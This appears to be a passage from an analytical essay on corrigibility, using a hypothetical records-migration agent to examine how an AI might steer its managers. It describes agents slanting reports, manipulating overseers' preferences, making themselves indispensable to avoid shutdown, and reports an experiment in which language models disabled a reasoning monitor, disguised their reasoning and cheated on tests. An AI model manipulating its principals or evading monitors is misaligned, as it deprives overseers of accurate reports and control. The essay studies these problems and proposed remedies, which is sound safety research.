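Here v is one set of values, v′ is another drawn at random, and v(d) is how good the outcome d is according to v. In both terms, everything others can observe about the person except their orders reflects v′, so only the orders can make the terms differ.

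Harms's example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, and otherwise bring one of the other two at random, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If her orders reflected random values, the meals would be worth 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. With servants who always bring what she orders, it rises to about 57. If the servants instead ignored her orders, read her body language and always brought her favourite, she would eat pizza every day, but her power would be zero because her orders would make no difference to what she ate.

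This measure detects some kinds of steering. If the agent tricked the managers into signing an approval they didn't understand, their signature would no longer depend on their values, so they would lose power. But the measure misses changes to their values. Managers who have come to care about audit trails order A because they want A, and the agent delivers it.

Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power by a second factor, the similarity between the principal's values and what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. One measure of similarity that he suggests is e^(−D). If the chance that the company comes to want B is q when the agent does nothing and p under the agent's actual policy, then

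D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose q is 0.4 and steering lowers the chance to 0.1. The similarity is then about 0.80, so steering lowers the agent's score by a fifth. But if the agent honestly reports a serious fault in A, and this raises the chance to 0.7, the similarity is about 0.83, so the agent loses nearly as much for telling the truth as for steering. The penalty also doesn't always deter steering, since an agent that could increase the managers' power by more than a quarter while steering them would still score higher by doing so.

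Harms admitted that the factor was crude and that he knew of no better one. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* mainly objects that nobody has found a principled line between counsel and manipulation, since even plain facts can change what a person wants. The essay traces the difficulty to how people think about free will. We feel manipulated when our actions seem to originate in someone else's will instead of our own. But every desire has causes outside the person who has it. The better an agent understood those causes, the less sense it could make of the idea that a choice was really the managers' own.

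The essay also considers an agent that has no opinion about what people end up wanting. Such an agent fits ordinary intuitions well, but it would teach difficult ideas poorly, because explaining them well requires caring whether the listener understands. This seems less of a problem in the records case, because an agent can work hard to make the managers understand both systems without caring which they choose. Before it has spent anything on A, it has no reason to care which they choose.

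Comparing people's values with what they would be if the agent did nothing also penalizes the agent, oddly, for correcting other people's lies. If a salesman for B lies to the managers and the agent corrects him, the agent loses points for moving their opinion. Harms suggested comparing the agent's policy only with what would happen if it froze for a moment, which would leave it freer to protect people from others. But the agent would then lose less by steering slowly. Suppose the migration agent lowers the chance of a switch from 0.4 to 0.1 over five weeks, by 0.06 a week, and each week's comparison starts from the opinion that the previous week's reports produced. The five similarity factors multiply to about 0.95, so the agent loses 5% of its score instead of 20%.

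Empowerment doesn't explain why Tuesday's command should win, either. Helping the woman get what she wants means buying apples if we ask her Monday self and oranges if we ask her Tuesday self. One version of Harms's formula gave equal weight to the principal at every moment. Under that version, if the principal had once commanded the agent to make paperclips, no number of later messages saying "I changed my mind" would have cancelled the command. Harms preferred to put most of the weight on the present, but that assumes the present should take priority instead of explaining why.

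Harms has since discarded the formula because of a worse flaw. It defines power as the difference between two outcomes, so an agent can increase its score by making the subtracted outcome terrible, which he realised could lead it to ruin the world. He still thinks corrigibility is the right target. Jeremy Gillen, his opponent in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, is not optimistic that corrigibility is an easier problem than the rest of AI alignment. Harms told Wiblin that his plan was "extremely dangerous" and that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full time, so there is little evidence about whether training could produce an agent like Cora.

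### Instructions meant to bind a later self

People sometimes give an instruction so that a later one won't be followed. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he asks to be released. A crew that always followed the latest instruction would untie him.

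Ulysses's earlier order has a strong claim because he foresaw the later one and knew what would cause it, and the song will stop affecting him once the ship has passed. Cora's drug might also have left Prince grateful, but Prince never asked for it. Alice gave an order like Ulysses's when she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will one day inherit large estates, which he means to give to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of the older man as somebody else. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

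Unlike Ulysses, the older nobleman is not under a spell, and he shows no sign of returning to his old ideals. If later commands win because people need to be able to correct their mistakes, he can say that the document was a mistake. But if the young man was right that losing his ideals would make him someone else, the older man cannot release his wife from a promise she made to another person. A delay would help Ulysses, because the ship would pass the Sirens before his order took effect, but it would not help the nobleman's wife, because her husband would ask again.

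It is also unclear whether a principal can give a command that no later command can cancel. Suber's *Conclusions and Explorations* treats the legal version of this question as a case of the old puzzle of whether an all-powerful being can irrevocably limit its own power. If a principal can always cancel such a command, the crew must untie Ulysses when he asks. If not, the principal has given up the power to correct the agent. The nobleman's document is a compromise, because he can still revoke it with his wife's consent.

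Companies may have good reasons to bind themselves too. Suppose that the managers warn the agent at the start that they tend to panic halfway through projects, and tell it to hold them to A if they do. After the agent has spent 50, they order a switch to B. Let's say that a quarter of such orders come from a panic that passes within a week, after which the managers want A again, and that the rest reflect a real preference for B. Stopping all work for a week would cost 5. These are the results for the company, judged by what it wants once any panic has passed:

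| What the agent does | If the managers are panicking | If they really prefer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at once | −30 | 40 | 22.5 |
| Finishes A regardless | 90 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Stops work for a week, then asks again | 85 | 35 | 47.5 |

Switching by mistake loses the company 120, whereas finishing A by mistake loses it only 20. The agent therefore does better to follow the earlier instruction than to obey the new one immediately if more than one new order in seven comes from panic. This is the same threshold as for the weight on an earlier preference. Pausing works best because the agent finds out whether the new order came from panic.

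However, a committed agent is a poor judge of whether its managers are panicking. Its stake of 50 in A gives it a reason to see panic in any order to switch, and to encourage the managers to bind themselves. An instruction that binds them deserves more weight if they volunteered it before the agent started work and if it covers what happened. A warning about cold feet, for example, doesn't cover a better product arriving from supplier B. Even the week's pause gives the agent a chance to influence the managers, because they will probably spend part of it asking the agent about A and B.

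## When may an agent argue for finishing what it started?

The managers would have good reason to ask the agent about A and B. It has done the work, so it usually knows better than anyone else what a switch would waste. If a rule against steering kept it from telling them, the company would sometimes be worse off.

As before, a company that now wants B should switch if A is worth only 30 to it. If A is worth 60, the company should finish A, because finishing nets 50 and switching nets 40. In that case, an agent that argues for finishing A is right, even though it has a stake in A.

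Now suppose A is worth 60, but the managers don't know whether finishing it would cost 10 or 40, which they think equally likely. Finishing would net either 50 or 20, an average of 35, so managers who hear nothing from the agent will switch and get 40. If the agent tells them the true cost, they will finish A if it is 10 and switch if it is 40, for an average of 45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the work of the philosopher Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as one of two opposite vices. The other is failing to offer advice that might help, which here would cost the company 5 on average.

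But an agent that recommends A whatever the cost is no better than a silent one. Managers who know it always recommends A learn nothing from the recommendation, so they switch and get 40, while those who trust it always finish A and average 35.

### Remaining costs and the value of A

An agent that wants the company to keep A can try to change what the managers believe about costs or how much they value A. Suppose A is worth 30 to them. If the agent relies on costs, it has to make them believe that B would cost more than 80 instead of 60. They can check that figure with supplier B, and if they don't, someone may notice the error later. The agent could instead persuade them that an audit trail is essential, so that A becomes worth more than 50 to them. Finishing A is then the better choice by their own standards, and checking the invoices later won't reveal a mistake.

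Values often depend on beliefs, so we can't simply let agents change people's beliefs and forbid them to change people's values. Kanwal and Tran cite earlier research in which inaccurate folk theories shaped what students wanted from their education, and correcting those theories changed the students' preferences. They propose that an AI system should at least not make the beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate. They apply this only to factual beliefs, not to moral disagreements.

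A slanted report can meet this condition. Suppose systems A and B each have ten good points, and the managers know three about each. The agent tells them six more about A, all true. Each of their beliefs about either system is at least as accurate as before, but they now think A has nine good points to B's three, when both have ten. The condition would rule out this report only if it also covered beliefs about how the systems compare.

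The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that accurate information might manipulate people through what it includes, as when nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose food for health instead of taste. Some defenders of such nudges reply that any way of presenting a choice influences what people choose, so influencing them deliberately is not manipulative. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway who can't avoid bumping into people but still has no right to bump a rival for the same job out of the door. Similarly, the migration agent has to mention one system first, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the order that helps A.

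### Permission, limits and later approval

A company could tell its agent which kinds of influence it welcomes. Ashton and Franklin want recommender systems to learn people's "preference-change preferences", their views about what may change their tastes and how. People generally like to develop through knowledge and experience, but they have not agreed to be changed by a manipulator. A system that could predict an item's effect on a user could ask before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

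This would help because managers differ in how they would receive the same argument. One may wish he cared more about security and welcome a report on audit trails, while another would see the same report as a sales pitch. An agent that stayed silent would fail the first manager, and Ashton and Franklin count it as a harm when a system prevents a change that someone wants.

But the agent could influence the permission too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might first change what people want to want and then change their other preferences with their consent, though they don't know how easy this would be. A migration agent could spend a month praising companies that stick to their plans, then ask the managers whether they would like help staying committed to A. To ask permission, the agent must also predict what will change the managers' minds, and it needs the same knowledge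 to steer them.

Kanwal and Tran propose to limit how much and how fast an AI system may change preferences, compared with a baseline policy. In the records case, we can measure the gap in week t as

gap(t) = |p(t) − q(t)|

where p(t) is the chance that the company wants B under the agent's actual policy and q(t) is the chance under the baseline. One limit applies to the sum of the gaps over the whole period and the other to the gap at any one step. Suppose that the baseline is a silent agent, which leaves the chance at 0.4, and that the review takes place after five weeks. As before, an honest report of a serious fault in A would raise the chance to 0.7.

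| What the agent does | Gap in weeks 1 to 5 | Largest gap | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slants every weekly report | 0.06, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Slants only the last report, heavily | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reports the fault in week 1 | 0.30 every week | 0.30 | 1.50 |

The honest warning uses five times as much of the allowance as last-minute steering, because the managers hear it early and its effect lasts. The limit on single steps doesn't distinguish the three policies. It is meant to slow change, but Kanwal and Tran define it as a cap on the size of the gap, regardless of how slowly the gap grew. Both limits compare average preferences, so they would miss an agent that changed the circumstances in which the company wants B without changing the overall chance that it wants B.

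A different baseline would help. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education, for example, the comparison might be with a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. If the baseline is a candid adviser who knows what the agent knows, the gap for the honest warning falls to zero. But someone must then work out what a candid adviser would have told the managers, which is what the limits were supposed to determine.

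Later approval is an even less reliable mark of legitimate influence. Another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions limits how dissatisfied people may be when they look back and judge by the preferences they end up with. A company the agent steered to A has spent 60 in all on a system worth 100 to it, and would change nothing. A company that switches halfway has spent 110 on a system worth 100, and may wish it had waited for B, which would have cost 60. Its regret is 50, so steering does better on this condition. Kanwal and Tran leave open which past decisions count as ones people could have made differently. If waiting for B doesn't count, neither company has any regret and both do equally well on this condition.

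People may also approve of what they have because they can't get anything else. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call a preference that forms in response to the available options an adaptive preference. By the time A is finished, the company may have no money left for B, and the managers may decide that B was never much good. If their approval were all that mattered, losing the chance to buy B would not have harmed them.

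Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. That seems right for managers who know that system B is out of reach and set about getting the most from system A. Unlike them, the fox in the fable makes a mistake, because it believes the grapes are sour, but it would make none if it merely stopped wanting them. Even when the managers' contentment with A is sensible, it is poor evidence that the agent was right to argue for A, because they would have made the best of either system.

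### Openness and the agent's role

The agent could tell the managers about its stake in A. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and on that view, a fully open agent would not be manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people usually notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, yet we still call them manipulative. An agent that had disclosed its stake could still end every report with the names of staff who gave up their weekends to work on A. Managers who thought B was better might see what the agent was doing and still feel too guilty about those staff to choose B.

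Disclosure can also do harm when the agent is right. Suppose again that A is worth 60 and would cost 10 to finish. Managers who know about the agent's stake may suspect that the real cost is nearer 25. Finishing A then seems to net only 35 instead of 50, so they switch and end up 10 worse off. The disclosure gives them a reason to doubt the agent's figures but no indication of how much to adjust them. The agent would do better to add evidence they can check, such as a list of the departments it still has to move.

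Perhaps the standard should come from the agent's job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences. On this view, a good general-purpose assistant admits that it is unsure what people want. When a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It also lets people's values change, but does not manipulate them. By this standard, the migration agent should mention B's offer even if nobody asks about it.

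However, the company has told the migration agent to deliver A and also relies on its advice about whether to go on. We let a barrister argue one side of a case because someone else argues the other. Managers can make good use of a one-sided case for A if they also hear from B's salesman and their own engineers, but not if they read only the agent's reports. So the same report could be legitimate in one company and not in another.

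The ideal of a good assistant also assumes that we can recognise manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. They suggest training assistants to meet people's judgments of what good assistance looks like. But someone who judged a single report about A's audit trail would probably find it accurate and helpful, because they couldn't tell from the report what the agent had left out.

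### True reasons chosen because they work

An agent might give the managers nothing but good reasons to finish A, and do so only because those reasons will win their approval. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician in a similar position. She finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she doesn't care about it at all.

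On one popular account, manipulators trick people by trying to give them beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider faulty. The politician is not doing that, since it is reasonable to accept good arguments for a true conclusion. Klenk thinks the politician is still manipulating the voters, because he sees manipulation as negligent influence. On his view, manipulators choose a method because it gets results, rather than because it helps people see what reasons they have, so they may give good reasons when doing so is effective.

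Klenk tests this by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. An agent fails if it sends the managers a table of costs but would have sent the names of tired staff had that worked better.

The managers have received good advice, but they also need to know how far they can rely on the agent. In the example where finishing A would cost either 10 or 40, a negligent agent reports the figures when the cost is 10 and finds some other argument for A when it is 40. The managers can't identify such an agent from one accurate report. They could learn more by running it again on invented records in which finishing A is expensive, to see whether it still recommends A.

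An agent can pass Klenk's test even if it has a stake in the outcome. A marketer who puts up a poster about the actual benefits of a medicine need not care about the aims of everyone who walks past it. By the same reasoning, the migration agent may want A to win, as long as it argues only by giving the managers real reasons.

Manipulating the managers into the right decision is harder to judge. If A is worth 60 and they are about to switch, a guilt trip that makes them finish it gains the company 10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Many allow that a good enough result can outweigh the wrong, for example when no less objectionable method would prevent a great harm. The migration agent can usually show the managers the costs instead, which is less objectionable. The guilt trip would work equally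 well if A were worth 30 and finishing it were a mistake.

### What a fair report would contain

None of these signs reliably identifies legitimate influence, and some philosophers doubt that any definition could cover every case of manipulation. Anne Barnhill, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that for many practical purposes we can ask which feature of an influence prompts the complaint. When an agent argues for finishing what it started, the complaint is often that it left something out, so we can at least list what its report should include.

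The report should start with the remaining costs. Switching to B would cost 50 more than finishing A, so the managers should switch only if B is worth at least 50 more to them than A. The agent is well placed to estimate the costs, and the managers can decide for themselves how much they want each system. The agent could also truthfully say that it has already paid for five-sixths of A, but saying so encourages managers who dislike waste to count past spending.

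The agent should also say how far off its estimate could be and how large an error would change which option is better. If A is worth 60 to the managers, finishing it is better only when the remaining cost is below 20. If similar work has already cost twice what the agent predicted, the agent should tell them.

The managers also need to know how much of the existing work a switch would save and how much it would waste. If conversion programs that cost 20 would also work for B, as in the earlier variation, switching would net 60, compared with 50 for finishing an A worth 60. If the report didn't mention that the programs could be reused, the company would make the wrong decision, even if every figure in the report were correct.

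The report should also make the best case for switching, in terms that someone who prefers B would accept. The agent could show a draft to a sceptical manager or to supplier B, but they can't add what the agent has learned only by doing the work. If A corrupts one record in a thousand, the agent may be the only one who knows, so it has to report that.

Finally, the report should record who chose the spending. People tend to favour projects they picked themselves, so the agent shouldn't describe the work as the managers' decision if they never made it. The report should also record when the money was spent, because spending before the review can change which option is better. Suppose A is worth 60 to the company, and the agent had spent only 20 on it when B appeared. Finishing A would then have cost another 40 and netted 20, while switching would have netted 40. If the agent spent another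 30 on A while it waited for the review, finishing now costs only 10 and nets 50, so the agent can truthfully recommend it.

The agent's advice to finish A is now correct, but the report should show the managers that it became correct because the agent spent another 30 before they had decided. Counting from the day B appeared, the company will net 60 − 40 = 20 instead of the 40 it could have had.

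## How can the reason or the means for steering be removed?

The migration agent gains by steering only if it has a stake in A and can change the managers' minds. Some remedies shrink the stake, some change how it counts toward the agent's score, and others limit the agent's influence on the managers' opinion.

### Commitments the company can undo

Suppose supplier A agrees to refund half of the 50 if the company leaves. Switching to B then scores 40 + 25 = 65, compared with 90 for finishing A, so the agent's stake falls from 50 to 25. Steering is worth 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 to the agent instead of 15. If the agent counts the effort of slanting the reports as a loss of 10, the refund is enough to stop the steering.

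If the agent loses nothing by slanting, it still does it, and the company now loses more each time it succeeds. A company that wants B would now get 65 by switching and 20 by finishing A, so it loses 45 when the agent talks it out of B, up from 20. The agent's stake and the company's loss always add up to 70, the difference in value between a wanted and an unwanted system.

| Spending on A that a switch would waste | Worth of steering to the agent | Average loss to the company if the agent steers |
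|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 6 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | None, because the agent has no reason to steer |

With an honest agent, the company switches 40% of the time, so the refund is worth 0.4 × 25 = 10 on average. If the agent steers, the company switches only 10% of the time, and the refund is worth 2.5. A company that pays supplier A extra for the right to leave could therefore lose money and never find out why it so rarely wants to leave.

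Staged spending also keeps the stake small. The company could tell the agent to stop spending on anything a switch would waste as soon as a rival system appears. Suppose B appears when the agent has spent 20. If the agent pauses there until the review, steering is worth 6 instead of 15. The pause also saves the other 30 whenever the company switches. With an honest agent, that saves 0.4 × 30 = 12 on average, so the pause is worthwhile if the delay costs less than 12. With an agent that steers anyway, the pause saves only 0.1 × 30 = 3 on average.

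Asking for approval before every payment would be slower still. If the managers reviewed each 10 spent on A and every review cost 2 in lost time, the six reviews would cost 12, twice the average loss from steering in the original case. The company would do better to require approval only for the few steps that are hardest to undo, such as paying the set-up fee. Frequent approvals could also bias the managers towards A, since people tend to favour projects they have chosen themselves.

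Switching off the old database may be the worst step to leave to the agent. If it did this before A worked, the managers could no longer stop the project without leaving the company with no records system. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) points out that an agent can avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable in this way. The paper therefore asks that an agent be "cautious", meaning that people could stop it without ending up below some acceptable level. Here, that would mean running and paying for both databases until the review. Somebody would also have to decide which steps are hard to undo, and the agent, which usually knows that best, could describe an irreversible conversion as routine tidying.

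### Compensating the agent for a switch

The designers could ensure that the agent loses nothing from a switch, instead of making the switch cheaper for the company. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI system that nobody fully trusts and a person in a room who is ready to blow it up. The system has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing that reason by making the system indifferent to the detonator.

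For the migration agent, the designers could add 50 to its score whenever the company orders a switch. It would then score 40 + 50 = 90 for switching and 90 for finishing A, so it would gain nothing by changing the managers' minds. If the designers added only 40, the agent would still score 10 more for finishing A. If they added 60, it would score 10 more for switching, and would gain by talking the managers into B.

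Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved the general version of this in *Corrigibility*. In their model, an agent acts, its programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some reward elsewhere to keep the button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will do the same to get the button pressed, and might harm people on purpose to alarm the programmers into pressing it. A migration agent with too large a credit could likewise botch the work on A until the managers gave up.

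The credit need not be exact if steering is costly. If moving the chance of a switch by 0.3 costs the agent 3, any credit between 40 and 60 will do. But the right amount changes as the work goes on. A credit fixed at 50 from the start would be far too generous after the agent had spent 20, because it would then score 90 for switching and only 60 for finishing A. Soares and colleagues' formula recalculates the credit after each action:

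credit = E[score | no switch] − E[score before credit | switch]

This removes the stake but creates other problems. Soares and colleagues show that, until it is settled whether the button will be pressed, such an agent behaves exactly as if nobody will press it. So the migration agent would plan as if the company could never want B. In the earlier variation, waiting scores 30 and committing to A early averages 20. With the credit, committing early scores 40 whatever the company decides, so the agent commits at once. The company is then 10 points worse off on average than if the agent had waited.

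An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the managers informed. If writing a paragraph about B takes any effort, the agent does best by leaving it out. Managers who never hear of B will finish A, and those who would have wanted B lose 20. The average loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8, more than the loss of 6 from an agent that steers. Carey and Everitt likewise criticize indifference methods in general for not leading the agent to inform people properly.

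Soares and colleagues call the third problem "managing the news". In their example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can raise this to 10 by building a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The compensation for a press equals what the agent expects when the button isn't pressed, which is now 10 because the button stays unpressed only after heads.

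The migration agent could do this with costs. Suppose a company values A at 100, and finishing A will cost either 10 or 40, with equal chances. The agent then scores 90 or 60 for finishing A, an average of 75, and the credit raises the score for every switch to 75 as well. If the agent can get the managers to switch whenever the cost turns out to be 40, A is finished only when it scores 90, so the credit raises every switch to 90 too. The agent gains 15 on average, even though the company should have paid the 40 to finish A.

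A later version, causal indifference, avoids some of this. Carey and Everitt explain that the agent plans for both orders, giving each a fixed weight that its actions cannot change. With weights of 0.6 for finishing A and 0.4 for switching, committing early again averages 20 and waiting gets 30, so the agent would wait. It would also take the trouble to make any program that moves records overnight stop when told to, whereas Soares and colleagues' agent would not accept even a slight inconvenience for that. But causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to mention B.

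How the agent's credit is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that credits the agent only with the value it expects once it has reached the point where people can press the button. This may not remove its reason to avoid reaching that point. If holding the review delayed the migration and left the agent 5 worse off, a credit calculated at the review would not make up for that loss, so the agent would still be 5 better off if it never held one. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims that a more elaborate design meets six requirements for a correctable agent, but only under several conditions, including physical measures to protect the button. For the migration agent, the "button" is the managers' opinion, which physical measures cannot protect.

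### Scoring that ignores the managers' change of mind

Designers can exclude from the agent's score whatever it gains by changing its managers' preferences, instead of compensating it for a lost stake. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for anything "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The paper's main example is people's preferences.

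Their method begins with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from one thing to another if the first directly affects the second. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a route of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its score. The designers cut the arrows through which the action reaches the delicate thing, and score the agent as if they were really missing:

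score of action a = E[U(a, Z₀)]

Here U is the ordinary score, and Z₀ is how the delicate thing would have developed if the agent had taken some default action instead of a.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10, and the long way round is worth 1. An ordinary agent shoves the person into the river and takes the short path. The new agent scores every action as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by shoving and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path, because it can still respond to a change in the delicate thing (here, the person's position) even though it has no reason to cause one.

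With plain tables of costs and progress as the default, the migration agent scores 70 whether its reports are plain or slanted. The counterfactual learning described earlier has the same effect, and Farquhar and colleagues consider it a special case of their method.

The diagram is harder to draw than it sounds, because the agent affects its score by several routes:

| Route to the agent's score | Example | Should the designers cut it? |
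|---|---|---|
| Work → remaining cost → score | Good conversion programs make A cheaper to finish | No |
| Reports → managers' preference → score | Pages about audit trails make the managers want A | Yes |
| Work → managers' preference → score | The managers grow attached to a half-built A | Probably |
| Reports → managers' knowledge → managers' preference → score | The managers learn that A corrupts some records | It depends on what they learn |

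If the designers leave the last route uncut, the agent can steer the managers through their beliefs. Cutting it removes the agent's gain from misleading them about B's price, but also its gain from warning them about a fault. In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, no route leads from the agent's action to the delicate thing, so an agent built this way gains nothing by giving good advice.

The designers must also say how the managers' preference would have developed. The simplest of the paper's three suggestions is to assume it stays as it is today. But an agent whose company now wants A would then plan as if this could never change, and would commit to A too early, as the compensated agent does. If it instead used a forecast with a 0.4 chance of a switch, it would wait. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot identify effects along chosen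 routes, so the forecast would need a simulator or further assumptions.

Even with a perfect diagram, the agent might change the managers' preferences by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues. It slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and interests drifted even under random recommendations. Removing the reason to influence people makes them safe only if they are "stable", that is, unlikely to be harmed by unintended influence. Managers who read about A every week because the agent is working on it may not be stable.

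### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson offers a recipe for turning almost any goal into one that accepts changes, with no loss of performance as long as nobody asks for a change. It works in four steps:

1. The designers let the agent refuse any change of goal at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for some other way of preventing one, such as the button in the grid described earlier.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how well its original goal would do if it took that action and refused all changes.
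3. It receives the predicted score as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, and counts no later rewards. It receives the same amount whether or not it really refuses.
4. It also receives a small bonus for accepting changes.

In symbols, with Q for the prediction and δ for the bonus,

reward = Q(action, refusing changes) + δ if the agent accepts changes

The agent picks the action that would be best if it could refuse, then accepts anyway because of the bonus.

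Whether this stops the migration agent from steering depends on its original goal. Suppose slanting its reports lowers the agent's score by 2 and the bonus is 1. An agent that values A at 100, whatever the company later wants, could refuse an order to switch and score 90 by finishing A. An agent scored by the company's final preference already does best to switch when the company wants B, so it gains nothing from being able to refuse.

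| Original goal | Reports | Predicted score if it refuses changes | Reward if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver A | Plain | 90 | 91 |
| Deliver A | Slanted | 88 | 89 |
| Satisfy the company's final preference | Plain | 70 | 71 |
| Satisfy the company's final preference | Slanted | 83 | 84 |

The transformation removes the first agent's incentive to slant its reports, which would otherwise have gained it 36 − 2 = 34. It doesn't stop the second agent, the one in the main example, from slanting its reports. That agent does so to make its present goal easier to satisfy, and is indifferent to whether anyone changes the goal. The transformation preserves whatever actions the original goal favours when refusal carries no penalty, and this agent's goal favours slanting in that case.

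Hudson states three assumptions. The original goal must not value its own survival for its own sake. The same action must have the same results whatever goal the agent has, apart from changes to the goal itself. And blocking a change must lower the agent's score, because the method does not discourage blocking that leaves the score the same. The last assumption may not hold for an agent that writes reports. A slanted report may take no longer to write than a fair one, in which case the first agent above scores 90 for either and has no reason to prefer the fair one.

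The tests so far are encouraging but narrow. In a grid where one kind of shutdown request came through an approved channel, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs in one layout and 92% in another. This was close to the maximum possible, because the request came only about 90% of the time. Agents trained in four other ways never got above 10%. In a second grid, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit could prompt a change of goal. Agents given a large reward for accepting the change often ignored other fruit to seek it out, which is the same problem as with the credit of 60.

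Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt said that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost nothing. They still cheated 92% of the time. The transformation made them accept being caught, which is all it is meant to do. The models had no chance to persuade anyone not to shut them down, so the experiment provides little evidence about slanted reports.

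### Influencing which correction arrives

An agent can accept every correction and still influence which correction it gets. This influence matters more when a company can choose among several systems to replace the agent than when the correction is a shutdown, which is much the same whoever orders it.

Suppose a third supplier, C, has a system that can use half of the work already done on A. Switching to C would cost 35, whereas switching to B would still cost 60, so the agent scores 65 if the company comes to want C and 40 if it comes to want B. The agent doesn't object to the managers' decision to leave A, but the difference of 25 gives it a reason to steer them towards C. If its reports raise the chance that they choose C from 0.5 to 0.8, its expected score rises by 7.5.

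If every correction leads to the same outcome, an agent with almost any other goal has a reason to resist. But if people might give many different orders depending on what the agent does, one of those orders probably suits its existing goal quite well. The agent then has less reason to resist correction and more reason to steer people toward giving that order. A company that monitored only for disobedience would see less of it and miss the steering.

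According to *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), the underlying reason is that an agent learning new values already has some. These existing values can affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process, which makes learning values different from learning facts.

A single credit for any switch doesn't solve this. If the agent gets 50 for leaving A, it scores 90 with B and 115 with C. The designers would have to offer 50 for B and 25 for C, and work out a separate credit for every other order the managers might give, including orders to delay the project or do half of it. The corrigibility transformation works better if the original goal would have the agent refuse every change, because the prediction then doesn't depend on what the managers order. But for goals under which the agent would welcome some changes, Hudson suggests using the better of two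 predictions, one for refusing and one for accepting. The prediction for accepting includes the benefit of a change that suits the agent, so the agent would again have a reason to bring that change about.

### Someone else to report and ask

The company could leave the agent's score as it is and stop relying on the agent's reports. Somebody with no stake in A would estimate the remaining costs, describe B and put the question to the managers. The agent would continue the work and answer that person's questions.

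Suppose the managers still talk to the agent, but its slant now lowers the chance of a switch by only 0.1. Steering is then worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the agent, and the company's average loss falls from 6 to 2. For that reduction alone, the company should be willing to pay up to 4 for the reporter, and more if the reporter also tells it about systems it would otherwise have missed.

Unlike compensation and path-specific scoring, this gives somebody a reason to inform the managers. But the reporter must be scored differently from the agent. A second copy of the migration agent, rewarded for the company's final satisfaction minus the remaining costs, would have the same 50 at stake. Two copies of a model may also encourage each other, as they did in Barkett and colleagues' study when they put more money into a failing division.

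The company could pay the reporter for accurate estimates, but it can check only the estimate for the system it chooses. If it finishes A, it never learns what B would have cost. The reporter therefore gains if the managers choose the system whose cost is easier to predict, and that will often be the half-built one. Hudson discusses this problem for AI systems that predict the results of possible actions, and suggests using two predictors in direct competition, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. Neither then gains from an easy choice, because it helps both equally, but two reporters would cost the company more than one.

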